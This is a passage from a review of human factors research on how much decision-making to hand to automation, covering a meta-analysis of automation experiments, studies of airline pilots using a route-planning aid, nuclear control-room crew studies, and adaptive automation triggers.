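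These comparisons rest on little data. Thirty students each had two failure trials, for a total of 60, or about six per level if the researchers spread them evenly. With so few trials per level, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of who selects.

### Combining 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation, including the experiments from 1995 and 1999. Few of the original articles reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results. Systems whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank.

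They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. To find it, one takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether the more automated one had the better result. If it did in every pair, tau is +1, and if it had the worse result in every pair, tau is −1. A tau of 0 means that there was no overall tendency either way. When some systems share a rank, the formula is

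τ = (B − W) / √(A × R)

- B is the number of pairs in which the more automated system had the better result.
- W is the number in which it had the worse result.
- A is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation.
- R is the number of pairs that differ in results.

The researchers averaged tau across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero. For workload, a negative tau means that more automation went with less work for the person. For the other measures, it means that more automation went with worse results.

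| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Negative | Zero or nearly zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Return to manual work | 9 | −.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

More automation improved routine performance but made it harder to return to manual work, as the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers concluded that there was no ideal middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk.

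Tau measures how consistent an effect is but not how large. An experiment that compares two systems can score only −1, 0 or +1, so a delay of two seconds counts as much as a delay of two minutes if both are significant. Small experiments are also more likely to score 0, because they often miss real differences. We therefore can't conclude from +.51 and −.34 that the benefits of automation outweigh its drawbacks. To compare them, a designer would still need the sizes of the effects and the harm done by each kind of error.

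### Is there a critical boundary at selection?

The researchers also proposed a critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that helps to choose an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers explained these results by suggesting that people maintain situation awareness when they choose actions themselves. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor return to manual work would be a serious problem.

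The −.90 rests on only two experiments, which weakens it as an argument for leaving the strategy to people. The other four in the group have no result for the return to manual work. The two scored −1 and −.82, which average −.91. Both came from the same laboratory in Berlin, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both experiments and on the meta-analysis. Without these two, the average for the other seven experiments on the return to manual work is only −.17, which is no longer distinguishable from zero in the researchers' own test.

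The score of −.82 comes from the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space cabin. When a valve or sensor failed, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level steady by hand during the one-minute repair. One group worked manually throughout. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and also carried out the actions if the student agreed.

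The students trained for a day, then worked through five 40-minute blocks, with the aids switched on only in the middle three. During those three blocks, students with aids correctly diagnosed almost every fault, compared with about 91% in the manual group. The group whose aid carried out the actions took 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds for the groups with either of the other aids. This was surprising because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid spent less time checking it and skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults.

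When the aids were switched off for the last block, students who had received only a diagnosis or a list of actions controlled the oxygen better than they had in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues found this difference by pooling the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third, and they describe the evidence for it as weak. All the groups remained equally good at diagnosing faults.

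The loss therefore appeared when the computer began to carry out actions, not when it began to recommend them. This ranking also explains the tau of −.82. The three aids form three pairs: the diagnosis-only and recommendation aids tie, and the aid that carries out actions does worse than each of them, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2). Tau is strongly negative for the range of automation as a whole, even though performance did not change between analysis and selection.

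The other Berlin experiment doesn't show where the boundary is either, because it had no group that received recommendations alone. It compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also repaired them. When students had been awake for over 20 hours, the more automated aid also caused them the most trouble when they returned to manual work.

This does not prove that automating selection is harmless. Once a student in the life-support task knew the fault, the right actions followed from the training, so a list of them took away little choice. But a dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed still has three plans to choose from. Manzey and colleagues also mention a contrasting result from a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used the same simulation. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it did better after the aid failed completely than people whose aid only recommended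 actions. They had spent more time checking the diagnoses, perhaps because they had a fixed interval in which to veto an action. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice from a computer is harder to handle than a breakdown, because the person first has to notice that something is wrong. Manzey and colleagues tested whether students would catch a single wrong diagnosis from a computer aid after 18 correct ones. They had told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and had told them to check it. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working manually, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

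The share who accepted it was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with added recommendations and 36% when the aid also carried out the actions. These differences were not significant. They are also weak evidence about selection, because all three aids made their mistake in the diagnosis. The battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence for a boundary at selection, because wrong advice did more harm when the computer ranked the options than when it only listed them.

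Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognize the error. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. A record that a dispatcher opened the traffic map before approving a plan would therefore be poor evidence that they had checked the plan.

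In the formal model, a supervisor's value depends on the share of the computer's errors they catch. Here that share was 57% for a first error, among people who had just completed several hours of training and had been explicitly warned.

### Does handing over the choice reduce situation awareness?

The meta-analysis found that situation awareness generally fell as automation increased. Endsley's experiments had mixed results, with situation awareness falling in the 1995 experiment (tau = −.84) but rising in the 1999 one (tau = +.60).

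Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Endsley and Kaber stopped the task to ask the students what was going on. The meta-analysis combined answers of this kind with indirect signs, such as failing to check information or following wrong advice. The life-support experiment contributed −.71, which must reflect how the students used the three aids, because its comparison of them included no questions about what the students knew. Someone who understands the situation well can still accept a bad recommendation, and checking every reading doesn't guarantee understanding.

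The tasks also differed in pace. In the box task, students had more to do than time allowed, so not having to select gave them time to look around, and they were unlikely to become bored in ten minutes. A person with a slower task may use the spare time to think about something else. This would explain how the same change could improve awareness in one experiment and reduce it in another, but neither experiment tested this by varying the pace.

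A dispatcher may face both conditions in one shift. Handing a routine choice to the computer could free up attention for the rest of the city when nine callers are on hold, but it could leave the dispatcher with nothing to keep track of at four in the morning, when there is one call an hour.

The meta-analysis may also have given workload in the 1999 experiment the wrong sign. It lists a tau of +.80, which would mean that workload rose with automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected. If the sign is wrong, the average for workload should be about −.38 instead of −.24, which would strengthen the case that automation reduces workload.

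### Later experiments

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared automation that recommends an action with automation that carries it out, in a task where participants tracked and classified vessels from a submarine. Recommendations improved performance on the task they covered and lowered workload, but performance on the participants' other tasks suffered. When the computer carried out the classifications, the other tasks did not suffer, and participants' situation awareness and return to manual work were no worse than with no automation. But when the computer began misclassifying vessels, these participants were less likely to notice than those who had received recommendations.

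An experiment on automated weapons had a similar result for engagement. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision than under full automation.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested a prediction drawn from the 2014 meta-analysis by giving 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the same six of 30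 conflicts.

Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many of them. The students with highlighting raised more false alarms. These results support part of the lumberjack hypothesis, although Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection. The more automated system both chose the manoeuvre and carried it out, so the delay can't be attributed to selection alone.

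Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. This counts against the idea that people miss failures only because automation leaves them with too little to do. It fits Endsley and Kaber's finding that relieving busy people of some work can improve their understanding. However, several effects of trust and fatigue from the same group's 2022 experiment did not reappear, so such relationships may be unstable.

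The findings of *Impact of Automation Levels in Different Information Processing Stages* (2026) are closer to the meta-analysis. More automation of information gathering and analysis improved performance. More automation of decisions and actions also improved performance, and it lowered workload but reduced situation awareness. The experiment combined decisions and actions into one stage, so it does not show which of them caused the drop in situation awareness.

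Designers can also divide selection itself, by letting a computer narrow the options and a person pick from the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this in a series of games. To decide which settings to try with people, the researchers first ran simulated players through the full range of a setting, from 0 to 1. The simulated players collected the most reward between 0 and 0.3, so the benefit of a shortlist depends on how the designer tunes it. Designers can use the score to tune a shortlist for a game, but they may have no similar measure for an ambulance service.

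### What students and staged failures can show

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the results, but three experiments are too few to rule it out. *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the hypothesis against critics who doubt that it applies in complex real workplaces.

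Students are suitable for comparing designs. When researchers assign them to aids at random and give everyone the same faults, differences between the groups are likely to come from the aids. The size of those differences is less likely to carry over to professionals at work. Students don't have a career's worth of knowledge to draw on when the computer stops, or old habits that might get in the way. The stakes are also lower in the experiments, since nobody dies if a student lets a coloured box reach the centre of the screen.

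Short experiments also can't measure the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The students in the life-support experiment used their aids for two hours. Those with the most automated aid had only just learned to control the oxygen by hand, and they missed the practice that helped the others improve. An experienced operator who has not done a job by hand for five years has a different problem, which could be more or less serious.

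Staged failures are usually more frequent than real ones. Griffiths and colleagues' system missed a fifth of all conflicts, so students had good reason to keep watching. People who have seen a computer work for a year without a mistake may watch it less closely, in which case these experiments underestimate the harm from automation. In the box task, the computer stopped and returned control to the student, which tests recovery. It doesn't test whether someone would notice a bad plan that seemed plausible, such as sending ambulances towards a football crowd, while the software appeared to be working normally.

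Most of the choices in these experiments were also narrower than a strategy. Students decided which box to eliminate, which repair to order or which aircraft to move, and the researchers usually knew the correct answer in advance. Pak and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, point out that researchers established the lumberjack effect only in people trained for tasks with clear limits. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI without such training or limits. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect persists, grows or changes for these users.

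## Experiments with professional pilots and control-room crews

Airline pilots often change their route in flight because a storm has moved, an airport has closed or a passenger has fallen ill. The crew works out a new plan with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers. Like the ambulance dispatcher, the crew has a fixed goal and several routes that look workable, and the best one depends on what happens in the next hour or two.

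*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports a study in which 30 commercial pilots from eight major airlines did this task. Layton, Smith and McCoy published the study in 1994. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning to use a planning aid, then worked through four cases while thinking aloud. One of the aid's two screens showed a map with the aircraft, the possible routes and the current or forecast weather. The other showed the fuel, times, altitudes and turbulence for each leg of a route.

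The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the aid. All three gave pilots access to the same weather information and left the final choice to them. The versions differed in how much, and when, the computer helped generate options.

| Version | What the computer did | Pilots who chose the poor route in the third case |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | Worked out fuel, times and altitudes for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 |
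| Route constraints | Also found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain, when asked | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | Also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one | 4 of 10 |

### A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio

In the third case, the aircraft had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, two minutes earlier and was heading for San Antonio, Texas. It was summer, and thunderstorms were scattered over a large area between the two cities. The aircraft could climb to 33,000 feet, but one of the storms on its path reached 43,000. The forecast showed the storms moving north and slightly east, and merging. The pilot could go around them to the east or to the west, but both routes had problems.

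The automatic version looked for a route with no turbulence and no rain, and proposed going east. This route ran between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of another intense one. If a pilot changed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed going west, which the researchers considered more reasonable.

The computer's model did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so the computer could route an aircraft through a gap between two storms on the forecast map. But summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could easily have grown together. Smith and colleagues chose the case because the computer's suggestion was poor, though they based the weather on real records.

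One pilot with the automatic version compared the suggested route with the original on time and fuel before looking at the weather. He then checked the weather and drew his own western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third. He accepted the computer's eastern route instead. He later told the researchers that he would prefer the western one.

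Several pilots in this group reasoned the same way. They ruled out the western route because of a single drawback, then took the computer's plan by default, with no sign that they had asked what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. Smith and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. Pilots with the automatic version were more likely than the others to explore both directions in detail in this case, but they judged their own route more strictly than the computer's.

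### How drawing a route changes what a pilot sees

The first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, shows another way a suggestion can influence a choice. The computer's route passed north of a line of storms and then turned towards the destination. Pilots who had to draw their own route plotted it point by point on an enlarged map. When they reached the turn, they could see that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a wider path, and some said the storm might move further north than predicted. Only two chose the route the computer would have suggested.

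Most of the pilots who received a finished route checked it on the national map, where it looked clear of the weather. Half of those with the automatic version appear never to have displayed the network of airways, which they would have needed to see what other routes they could take. The computer's route was reasonable in this case, so skipping the closer look did no harm. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

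Drawing a route by hand didn't always lead to a good choice, though. The one sketching-only pilot who chose the poor route to San Antonio picked one point at a time, each time moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also used the forecast map to plan the first part of the flight, where the current map showed no storm in the way. Another pilot in this group flew east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

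In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the computer clearly helped. The routes north and south of the storm were about the same length, but the northern route had a tailwind and the southern route had a headwind. Nearly all the pilots with computer-generated routes went north. Four of the ten without them went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots in the sketching-only group had not looked at the winds.

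The fourth case had no clearly right answer. A single storm stood near Dallas. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting that way. The southern route was safer but used about 2% more fuel. Pilots disagreed about which route to take whichever version they used, and the version had no clear effect on their choices. Smith and colleagues conclude that people need tools for building their own plans even when the computer offers some, because people weigh risks differently and there is no objective way to settle who is right.

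### How much weight the result can bear

The study is best known for finding that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, four out of ten instead of one out of ten. If the design had made no difference, groups of this size would still differ by at least that much about 30% of the time, by a standard exact test. There is stronger evidence that the design changed how pilots searched than that it changed how many ended up with the poor route.

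The pilots had between 1,200 and 28,000 hours of commercial flying, and the researchers found no apparent relationship between experience and performance. With only ten pilots per version, they could have missed a modest relationship.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground and may look after many flights. The experiment examined when a computer's suggestions help or harm dispatchers' planning, how the suggestions change their thinking, and how well they recognise and solve a replanning problem. If the dispatchers were split equally into three groups, each group would have nine people, so this experiment too could detect only large differences in the final choice.

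### The researchers' design advice

Smith and colleagues consider "keep the person in the loop" too simple a rule, because a pilot who did all the planning also chose the dangerous gap. They suggest having the computer search for routes and present the best of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might ask which would be better if the forecast was wrong. They had not tested this, and they warn that pilots might still fixate on the computer's alternatives and fail to notice that all of them were poor.

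They also propose that the computer should warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such a route. Displays should make it obvious whether the weather shown is current or forecast. A second person could check the plan, with the crew reviewing the dispatcher's route or the dispatcher reviewing the crew's.

A warning about nearby storms would have helped on the way to San Antonio. But the researchers could have written that warning only because they already knew what was wrong with the computer's reasoning, and designers cannot write warnings for weaknesses they do not know about.

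The pilots liked the aid. One said of airline operations staff, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Another said, as praise, that using it was "like delegating responsibility".

### Nuclear crews and automated procedures

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested whether automation harms professionals in a realistic control room as it harms students in the laboratory. They looked for the lumberjack effect, the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. Their data came from a 2002 experiment that other researchers had designed for a different purpose, using a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

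Eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the written steps for running or testing equipment. Each crew worked once without automation of the procedure and once at each of three degrees of automation, in random order.

The scenarios had three phases:

- For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of these failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not go on, because the conditions for its next step were not met.
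- A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical fault, then brought the relief system into use. The crew had to shut a separate block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
- Finally the reactor shut down automatically. This opened the relief valves again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck one once more.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the failure, or how heavy their workload felt. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

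Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the four laboratory experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that had not used students. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four had measured the return to manual work, and it found no significant effect.

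These results are weaker evidence than they appear because the samples were small. The experiment in which automation seemed to worsen routine performance had only six participants, and another had three per condition. The experiment that measured the return to manual work tested 20 air traffic controllers, who did somewhat better without the aid than with an unreliable one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so the meta-analysis scored it as zero. With so few studies of professionals, there is good reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to them, but not enough evidence to rule it out.

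Jamieson and Skraaning also describe three other simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one, at the French utility EDF in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance when the automation failed. The lumberjack effect predicts the gain in routine work, but it also predicts worse performance when automation fails, which this study did not find. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

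In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the results for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, and experts examined 17 probable cases. The researchers did not find the decline they expected.

The third study, from 1998, raises a more basic problem. A hypothesis about the degree of automation is hard to test in workplaces where nobody can say which of two arrangements is more automated. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting how often, and for how long, the plant's automatic devices were active, but different reasonable ways of counting could produce almost any ranking. Several airlines had a similar problem after writing policies around fixed levels of automation. They rewrote the policies because pilots switch autopilot features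 on and off in many combinations, which don't fit a single order from less to more automated.

### The reply by Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but replied in 2020 that this one was not a proper test. Three of them were among the researchers behind the hypothesis and the meta-analysis. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the group's five criticisms and kept their conclusion. They defended the study again in 2024.

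**The aid did not fail.** The lumberjack effect is about what happens when automation stops or gives bad advice. In the nuclear study, a plant valve failed while the procedure system kept working as designed. Wickens and colleagues point out that a more automated aid may well help people manage a fault in something else. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow, because the procedure system could not carry on once the valve had stuck. In 2024, another defender of the lumberjack effect agreed with them, accepting that many real failures are of this kind, but upheld the other four criticisms.

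The crews had an advantage over the pilots bound for San Antonio. When the valve stuck, the procedure stopped, so the crews knew that something needed their attention. The pilots had no such sign, because the flight-planning aid's bad route looked like any other.

**The study did not measure routine performance.** The hypothesis concerns a trade-off, but the study measured only one side of it, as Jamieson and Skraaning said in the original paper. The EDF experiment measured both sides, though with the weaknesses already described.

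**The awareness measure was indirect.** After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight readings, such as pressures or temperatures, had been to the way events developed, and they scored well if their ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A good score might also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Because the questions came at the end, an operator who had been confused for ten minutes could still answer them correctly.

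Jamieson and Skraaning reply that nobody has properly validated any measure of situation awareness for this kind of work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis itself included indirect measures. They also say that the rating method was a practical substitute for an eye-tracking measure, which had agreed moderately well with direct questions in two earlier studies (correlations of about 0.5). But that agreement supports the rating method only indirectly, because it was the eye-tracking measure that was tested. The evidence that awareness increased was also not very strong. A test for a steady upward trend was significant at p = 0.01, but the overall test of differences between the four conditions gave p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

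**The study had only eight crews**, so it could have missed real differences in failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that its statistical power may have been weak for response time and task performance. They added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which raised the power to 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The differences in response time (p = 0.78) and task performance (p = 0.70) were still far from significant. This is their best answer, and it makes a large effect in this task unlikely, but it doesn't address the type of failure or the missing routine measure.

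**The operators' ratings were consistent with the hypothesis.** Operators reported more difficulty in following the procedure as its automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the hypothesis makes no prediction about how people feel, and that the operators may have been unused to the new system or disliked it. This is fair, but the ratings differed more clearly between conditions than the awareness scores did (F = 5.12 against F = 2.68 on the same overall test), so it is odd to base an argument on the awareness scores and set the ratings aside. The operators may have been struggling and made up for it with extra effort, which would hide the difficulty from the performance measures. Workload did not differ significantly, so the study can't confirm this.

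In 2024 the critics also objected that a valve stuck in every scenario, so after the first one the crews would hardly have been surprised. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the solution was far from obvious even then. Some crews discovered that they could shut the block valve, some tried less effective methods, and some never solved the problem. The researchers added that they had randomised the order of the conditions, which prevents practice from consistently favouring one of them. Neither answer restores the surprise that is central to the hypothesis about failure.

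### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had been vague about which failures are suitable for testing predictions about people. Their classification, set out in full in Skraaning's *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), separates failures of the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from what they call systemic failures. In a systemic failure, the software may work as its designers intended but rely on a faulty sensor, mask a fault in the equipment, or operate in conditions it was not built for. Other categories cover poor interaction between people and automation, such as hidden modes of operation, and mistakes by operators or their organisations, such as inadequate training.

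The flight-planning aid is a good reason to use the broader definition of failure. On the flight to San Antonio, it found the best route by its own criteria, but those criteria were inadequate for the weather. Four of the ten pilots who received its suggestion chose to fly between two severe storms. The aid had no bug and lost no power, so this would not be a failure if we counted only breakdowns.

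Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification and argued that, for operators, any loss of the automation's support is a failure of the automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) attributed the problem to displays that don't show the crew what the automation is doing, whether or not it is working as designed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to study failures within systems of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed how the idea of automation failure reaches its limits as the system is defined more broadly.

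Skraaning and Jamieson accepted some of the suggested additions but did not want the definition to cover every bad outcome, since an experimenter must be able to build a failure into a scenario. Critics pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed and said they were running experiments to find out.

There was wider agreement that existing experiments use too few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. One laboratory researcher admitted that participants in most studies, including his own, face a fixed number of failures at random times. Unlike people at work, they have no chance to learn when the automation is likely to be wrong. An experienced dispatcher, for example, might know that the routing software is bad on match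 days and check it more carefully then.

The new experiments at Halden use a simulator of a small modular reactor, with one operator at a time. According to Skraaning, the automation in these scenarios pursues its goals without detecting a fault in the plant, masks the fault from the operator, or works against another automatic system. The researchers aim to find out how such failures affect people and then test ways of helping them. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, scheduled a talk on the second experiment for a meeting in May 2025.

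### Should the computer propose first?

The two studies conflict less than the dispute suggests, because they automated different things. The pilots had to choose a strategy, and the computer offered them one. In the nuclear study, engineers had written the procedure in advance, and the experiment varied how much of it the computer ran. The choice left to the crew was what to do about the stuck valve, and the procedure system had no plan for that. The lack of harm there is therefore weak evidence that a computer can safely propose a strategy. It is better evidence about execution, since automating the steps of a known procedure did not noticeably impair the crews' handling of a fault they could see in that task.

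The evidence on what happens when the computer proposes first comes mostly from 30 pilots. When the computer offered a route, their search changed in ways that are easy to miss from outside. As with the students in the life-support experiment, a log of the San Antonio flight would have looked like careful review, but the pilot later disowned the choice.

The suggestions also brought real benefits, which a designer has to weigh against the dangerous routes. The balance depends on how common storms like the one on the way to San Antonio are. The researchers picked that case because the computer did badly in it, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are. Suppose one storm in twenty is like that one and the rest are like the one on the way to Joliet. Taking the results at face value, in 100 flights the automatic version would prevent about 38 slow routes and cause between one and two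 additional dangerous ones. Drawing routes by hand would then be better only if a dangerous route was more than about 25 times as bad as losing eight minutes and 3% of the fuel, and most passengers would say that it was. If only one storm in two thousand is like the San Antonio one, a dangerous route would have to be more than 2,600 times as bad.

Having the computer wait until the pilot has thought about the problem may not be enough to prevent poor choices. The route-constraints version came close to this, because pilots had to say what they wanted before the computer offered anything, yet three of those ten pilots still chose the poor route. Groups of ten are far too small for a difference between three and four pilots to be meaningful. The limits pilots set also affected which route the computer suggested. A pilot who asked for no turbulence and no rain, which sounds cautious, got the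 dangerous route, while one who accepted a little of both got the safer one.

That is a reason to show what each plan depends on, as well as to offer more than one. If the display reads "East, if the gap between the storms stays open" instead of showing only a line on a map and a fuel figure, a pilot can check that condition against his own knowledge of Texas weather. A note that the northern route depends on ordinary Saturday traffic would help the ambulance dispatcher in the same way.

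## Experiments on who decides the division of labour

The flight-planning aids and the nuclear procedure system kept the same division of labour throughout each run. A dispatch service could vary it. The dispatcher might choose every route on a quiet morning, let the software choose while nine callers are on hold, and take over again when a bridge closes. A person or a machine then has to decide when to switch.

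In adaptive automation the computer changes the division of labour, while in adaptable automation the person does, as users of coding agents do through permission settings. Researchers call the power to make this change invocation authority. People and computers can share it much as they share the choice of a route. The computer can suggest a change, make it unless the person objects, or impose it.

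*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a trade-off between letting the computer divide the work and letting the person do it. People may be unable to predict what the computer will do next if it decides, but deciding for themselves gives them an extra job, which may come at a bad moment. Pilots already face this problem when a controller changes the runway and they have to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent.

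### What makes the computer switch

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list four kinds of trigger, which designers can also combine:

- **Critical events.** The computer takes over when a particular event happens, such as an attack on the aircraft. Designers have to foresee the event, and the rule ignores how well the person is coping.
- **The person's performance.** The computer steps in when the person's score on some task falls below a threshold. Detecting a decline can take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes.
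- **The person's body.** The computer estimates workload from signs such as heart rate or pupil size. These change faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they worked in rough field conditions.
- **A model of the person.** The computer switches when the model predicts that people will do badly. Everyone gets help at the same time, whether or not they need it.

Most of this research uses workload as the reason to switch, although *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that workload is hard to define concretely. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* explored situation awareness as an alternative, with eight people in each of two experiments. The researchers measured it by freezing the simulation and asking participants questions, which would not be possible in a working control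 room.

Switching automation on and off according to workload has had some success. In a 1997 experiment by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, software advised military air traffic controllers on aircraft descents. The controllers' heart rates and pupils indicated less strain when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always there. In a 2007 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle while watching a map for changes. If they had noticed fewer than half of the changes, the software began identifying the aircraft's targets for them. Participants helped in this way then noticed more changes than people who got the same help at a fixed time.

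In these experiments the software advised on descents or identified targets. A workload trigger is riskier when it hands over the choice of strategy, because the dispatcher tends to be busiest when something unusual has happened. In the earlier cost example, the computer was better in ordinary cases and the dispatcher in unusual ones. Suppose that every unusual case is busy and every ordinary one is quiet. A workload trigger would then give the unusual cases to the computer and the ordinary ones to the dispatcher, at a total cost of 542.5, compared with 447.5 for the computer alone and 292.5 for the dispatcher alone. The trigger would help only if pressure reduced the dispatcher's accuracy in unusual cases below the computer's 20%.

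A critical-event trigger could also work in reverse, with the computer normally choosing the strategy and an event such as a bridge closure returning the choice to the dispatcher. If the trigger never returned an ordinary case by mistake, it would have to return at least 62% of the unusual ones to do better than the dispatcher choosing alone. The designers would have to list the triggering events in advance, and they might miss some, such as football matches.

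### Switching different parts of an air traffic task

In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) tested which parts of a job a computer can take over and hand back without disrupting the person. Forty students, in five groups of eight, searched a simulated radar display through a small movable window. They had to find each aircraft, make contact with it and clear it to land before it reached the centre or hit another. They also watched a gauge and pressed a key whenever its pointer strayed.

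The gauge measured how much attention a student had to spare. When a student's score fell one standard deviation below their practice average, automation of the aircraft task turned on. When the score rose one standard deviation above that average, the automation turned off. Students had no warning of either change.

| Group | Help with the aircraft task |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The computer moved the search window |
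| Information analysis | It listed each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision |
| Decision making | It listed the aircraft in the order to clear them |
| Action implementation | It issued the clearance once the student had made contact |
| Manual control | None |

When the help was on, students in the action group cleared the largest share of aircraft, although the difference was significant only by a loose standard (p < 0.1). In the second of two 20-minute trials, this group also did better while working manually than the group that never had help. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better when a computer switches its help on and off for searching or acting than for analysis or decisions.

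The comparison is not quite fair to the analysis and decision groups. They had six aircraft on the screen at a time, while the acquisition and action groups had five. The researchers chose these numbers to even out the workload, but they scored students by the percentage of aircraft cleared, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra aircraft.

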